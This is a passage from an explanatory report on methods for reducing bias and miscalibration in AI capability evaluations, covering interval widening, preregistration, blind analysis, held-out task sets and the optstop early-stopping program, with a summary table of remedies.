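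Before widening its intervals, the team should check whether its misses fall mostly on one side. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the intervals extend 8.2 points either side, which is correct for 90% coverage, but the midpoints are all 7 points too low. Coverage is then 60%. Multiplying the width by 1.95 raises it to about 96%, but the intervals are nearly twice as wide as they need to be. Moving the midpoints up by 7 points restores 90% coverage without widening.

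The scale used to stretch the range also matters. If a forecast puts a time horizon between 2 and 8 hours, stretching that range by a factor of 1.95 in hours gives a lower bound below zero. Time horizons tend to grow by doubling, so it makes more sense to stretch the range in doublings. The middle is then 4 hours, and the corrected range extends 1.95 doublings each way instead of one, from about 1 hour to about 15.5 hours.

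### When past errors don't carry over

All these corrections assume that the next error will come from the same source as the earlier ones. A new model can break that assumption even if the same people make the forecast in the same way. If the old errors came from steady progress that was a little faster or slower than expected, forecasters can't use them to estimate the error when a new training method makes a model far better than its predecessors. Multiplying the range by 1.95 may then still leave the outcome far outside it.

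A record of past forecasts also can't be used directly when the test changes. For example, METR's new task suite gives the same models different time horizons than the old one did. The same is true if evaluators raise the token budget from 2.5 to 50 million, or if scores approach a ceiling, where forecast errors shrink because no model can score much higher.

If forecasters learn that their ranges were too narrow and start giving wider ones, applying the old widening factor corrects them twice. A new forecaster may not share the old one's habits. A factor calculated from benchmark scores also doesn't necessarily apply to estimates of attacks or damage, for which there are hardly any outcomes to check.

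A team can keep separate records for each task suite and budget, and start new ones after a major change. It should publish the original range next to the corrected one, so that readers can see how much of the width comes from the correction. If past records contain several breaks in the trend, the errors from those breaks are more relevant than the average error. There will rarely be enough of them to calculate a correction factor, so the team will usually have to set the width by judgement and say so.

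### Registering the plan

Widening the range doesn't correct a test that an expected score has already influenced. If a team stopped improving its prompts at 40% because it expected that score, fixing the problem requires changing what the team does during the test.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. They can keep the plan private, share it with a review board or publish it. At the end of the sixth phase, they file the final report alongside the plan and explain every deviation. Evaluators may change the plan when a pilot run reveals a problem, but readers can see that they changed it.

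Writing the plan before testing makes it harder to choose settings or analyses after seeing the scores. A team that tried five combinations of prompt and scaffold couldn't quietly report only the one that matched its forecast. The plan can also prevent early stopping if it includes a rule for ending capability elicitation, such as stopping when a round adds less than 2 points. To prevent selective checking, the plan would have to state how many transcripts the team will read and how it will choose them.

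A preregistration date proves little if the evaluators could already have tested the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines preregistration as finishing the plan before evaluators start setting up the model for testing, which solves most of this problem for an outside team with no earlier access. A developer can run its own model at any time, so outsiders have to take its word that it finished the plan first. The Network's definition also includes draft reports of the results, so a team that follows it should prepare one for each possible outcome.

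Carro and colleagues point to medicine and psychology, where preregistration tends to reduce false positives, but they don't yet have comparable evidence from AI. Five of their six examples of the protocol are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. The protocol could well help, but nobody has measured how much it changes evaluators' results.

### Hiding the score until the work is done

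A registered plan can't anticipate every decision. When an unexpected bug appears, someone has to decide whether to rerun the test, and that person may know which choice would bring the score closer to the forecast. Physicists deal with this through blind analysis, which hides the result from them while they work. In one form, a computer adds a secret number to the measurements. The team corrects errors, chooses cut-offs and sets error bars while seeing only the altered result. It then removes the secret number and publishes the result without further changes.

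Evaluators could do the same with a model's scores:

$$y_{\text{shown}} = y + \delta$$

Here $y$ is the real score and $\delta$ is a secret offset, perhaps between −20 and +20 points. If the real score is 60% and the offset is −12, the team sees 48%. The team can't tell whether the result agrees with a forecast of 40%, so the forecast gives it no reason to stop or to look for a fault. But it can still improve its prompts, because a real gain of 5 points still appears as 5 points.

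Reviewers could work out the real score by counting the successes in the transcripts. To prevent this, someone outside the team could select the same number of successful and failed runs for review, whatever the real success rate is. Very high and very low scores are harder to hide. If the offset is at most 20 points, for example, a displayed score of 110% reveals that the real one is at least 90%. In a safety test, the person who holds the offset should also be able to end the blinding at once if the real score suggests serious danger.

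Blind analysis protects against more than a registered plan does because it covers unplanned choices as well as planned ones, provided that nobody learns the real score too soon. It doesn't reveal a fault that the team overlooks for other reasons, and it can't help if the team fixed a low token cap before the test began. The support for it comes from physics, especially cases like the supposed free quarks. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't replace a trial with AI evaluators.

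### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

Evaluators who keep refining their prompts can instead overestimate the model's capability, because the best of many prompts scores well partly by luck. To address this, the UK AI Security Institute splits the tasks into three sets with no overlap, a method the Network recommends as a starting point. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on about 2–5 tasks, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and compute the final score on the remaining 20–30%, which they don't look at during tuning.

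Scoring only held-out tasks widens the interval, because fewer tasks contribute to the reported score. Suppose a team has 71 hacking puzzles and uses 3 for exploring, 51 for tuning and 17 for the final score. With five runs per puzzle and the same spread of difficulty as in Miller's example, the 95% interval is about ±16 points. Using all 71 puzzles would narrow it to ±8, but the interval would be centred on a score that tuning had inflated. The Network notes that the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentages, so a team with thousands of tasks could tune on a small fraction of them.

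Related tasks should be in the same set. If two puzzles use the same vulnerable server and only one is in the tuning set, the team may tune its tools to that server and raise the score on the other puzzle.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the rest of the Institute's approach, in which researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and work through the prompting techniques that could improve performance. They report failed attempts to improve the score as well as successful ones. A checklist of techniques gives researchers a reason to keep searching after the score reaches their forecast, and reporting failures makes it harder to present one lucky setting as the obvious choice. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. That shows why a thorough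 search matters, but not that a checklist makes teams search more thoroughly.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A team should plan enough runs to avoid a wide interval, but not so many that it wastes money that could have paid for a larger token budget. A team that watches the score and stops when it looks right can bias the result, as the earlier example of a 20-attempt test showed.

AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, describes optstop, Pilditch's free program that ends tests based on the width of the interval. It applies one rule to repeated attempts at a single task and another to a whole group of tasks. By default, it uses 97% intervals and stops testing when an interval is less than 5 points wide. It also stops when the slope of the interval's recent widths indicates that the interval is no longer narrowing. Otherwise, testing continues to the planned maximum.

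A long series of failures produces a narrow interval near zero, so optstop applies stricter rules when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the target, which means the interval has to be less than 1 percentage point wide, and it makes the rule about slopes five times as strict.

In a simplified calculation with a flat prior and independent attempts, an unbroken series of failures would narrow the 97% interval to less than 5 percentage points after 68 attempts and less than 1 point after 348. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 50% chance of failing 68 times in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing 348 times. The real program uses a hierarchical model, so its numbers will differ.

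Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. The program would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts, and the average score changed by only 0.6 percentage points. The largest change was 2.2 points. None of the settings tested the safeguard for rare successes, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch examined it separately.

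The tests used ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, so they don't show how many attempts optstop would save on long hacking tasks. AISI says it will save fewer on tests with fewer planned attempts. Removing most of the attempts can also leave important skills untested. In the setting where optstop removed 97% of attempts, it stopped after 54, so the model had tried at most 54 of the 200 tasks. That is enough for an average writing score, but in a safety test the missing tasks might include the only ones about writing exploits. Evaluators can reduce this risk by putting each important skill in its own group, since optstop decides when to stop separately for each group.

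A narrow interval can also miss the true value more often than it should. In Pilditch's simulations, the program's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time when tasks differed moderately in difficulty. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals would have to be about 1.5 times as wide to contain it 94% of the time.

Evaluators who retest a model on the same benchmark can also use its earlier score as the expected score and centre the prior on it. Pilditch notes that this can narrow the intervals and end the test sooner. With the default settings, the data should override a wrong prior within roughly 10–20 tasks.

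Optstop can correct a badly chosen number of runs, but not a low token budget or a weak prompt, which affect every run. If a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and would succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, optstop will measure the 5% efficiently and put a narrow interval around it. The best use of the savings may therefore be a larger token budget.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

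| Method | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds before the best estimate | Bounds too close to a guess | No effect on width or coverage in three experiments | Almost none |
| More-or-Less Elicitation | Bounds too close to a guess or anchor | Better coverage in four experiments, partly because of the starting range | Software and a few minutes per question |
| Bins | Neglect of unlikely values | Promising experiments outside AI | More answers per question |
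| Weighting experts | Too much trust in overconfident experts | Records from professional panels | Questions with known answers |
| Numerical widening | Ranges that are regularly too narrow | The team's own past errors | A long record that still applies |
| Preregistration | Choices made after seeing the score | Experience in other sciences | Planning time |
| Blind analysis | Checks and choices that depend on the score | Cases from physics | An outsider to hold the offset |
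| Separate final tasks | Prompts that fit the quirks of the tasks | A statistical argument | A wider final interval |
| Optstop | A badly chosen number of runs | Nine settings with ordinary benchmarks | Setting up the program |

For most teams, a registered stopping rule and a separate final set are probably the best place to start. They take little effort and address faults that can occur even if nobody is biased. Blinding is worthwhile when a team has a strong forecast and many decisions left to make. Numerical widening should come last, because correcting the procedure will change the errors used to calculate the widening factor.

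Any method that rewards coverage alone will also encourage uselessly wide ranges. Welsh and Begg point out that even a range somebody is certain about needs limits. Nobody has to allow for a temperature of 400°C at Heathrow Airport, because the jet fuel would have ignited. Statisticians discourage excessive width with a score that penalises both width and misses. For a 90% range from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $x$, the penalty is

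$$(u - l) + 20 \times (\text{distance by which } x \text{ falls outside})$$

If the outcome is 55%, the penalty is 310 for the range 30–40%, 35 for 25–60% and 100 for 0–100%. If the outcome is 37%, the penalties are 10, 35 and 100. The narrow range can therefore be the best choice, but if it typically misses by 15 points, it beats 25–60% only if it misses less than about once in 12 forecasts.

If developers add safeguards whenever the upper end of a range is above 50%, they will add them to every model given a range of 0–100%, including harmless ones. After a few such cases, they may start to ignore the upper end.
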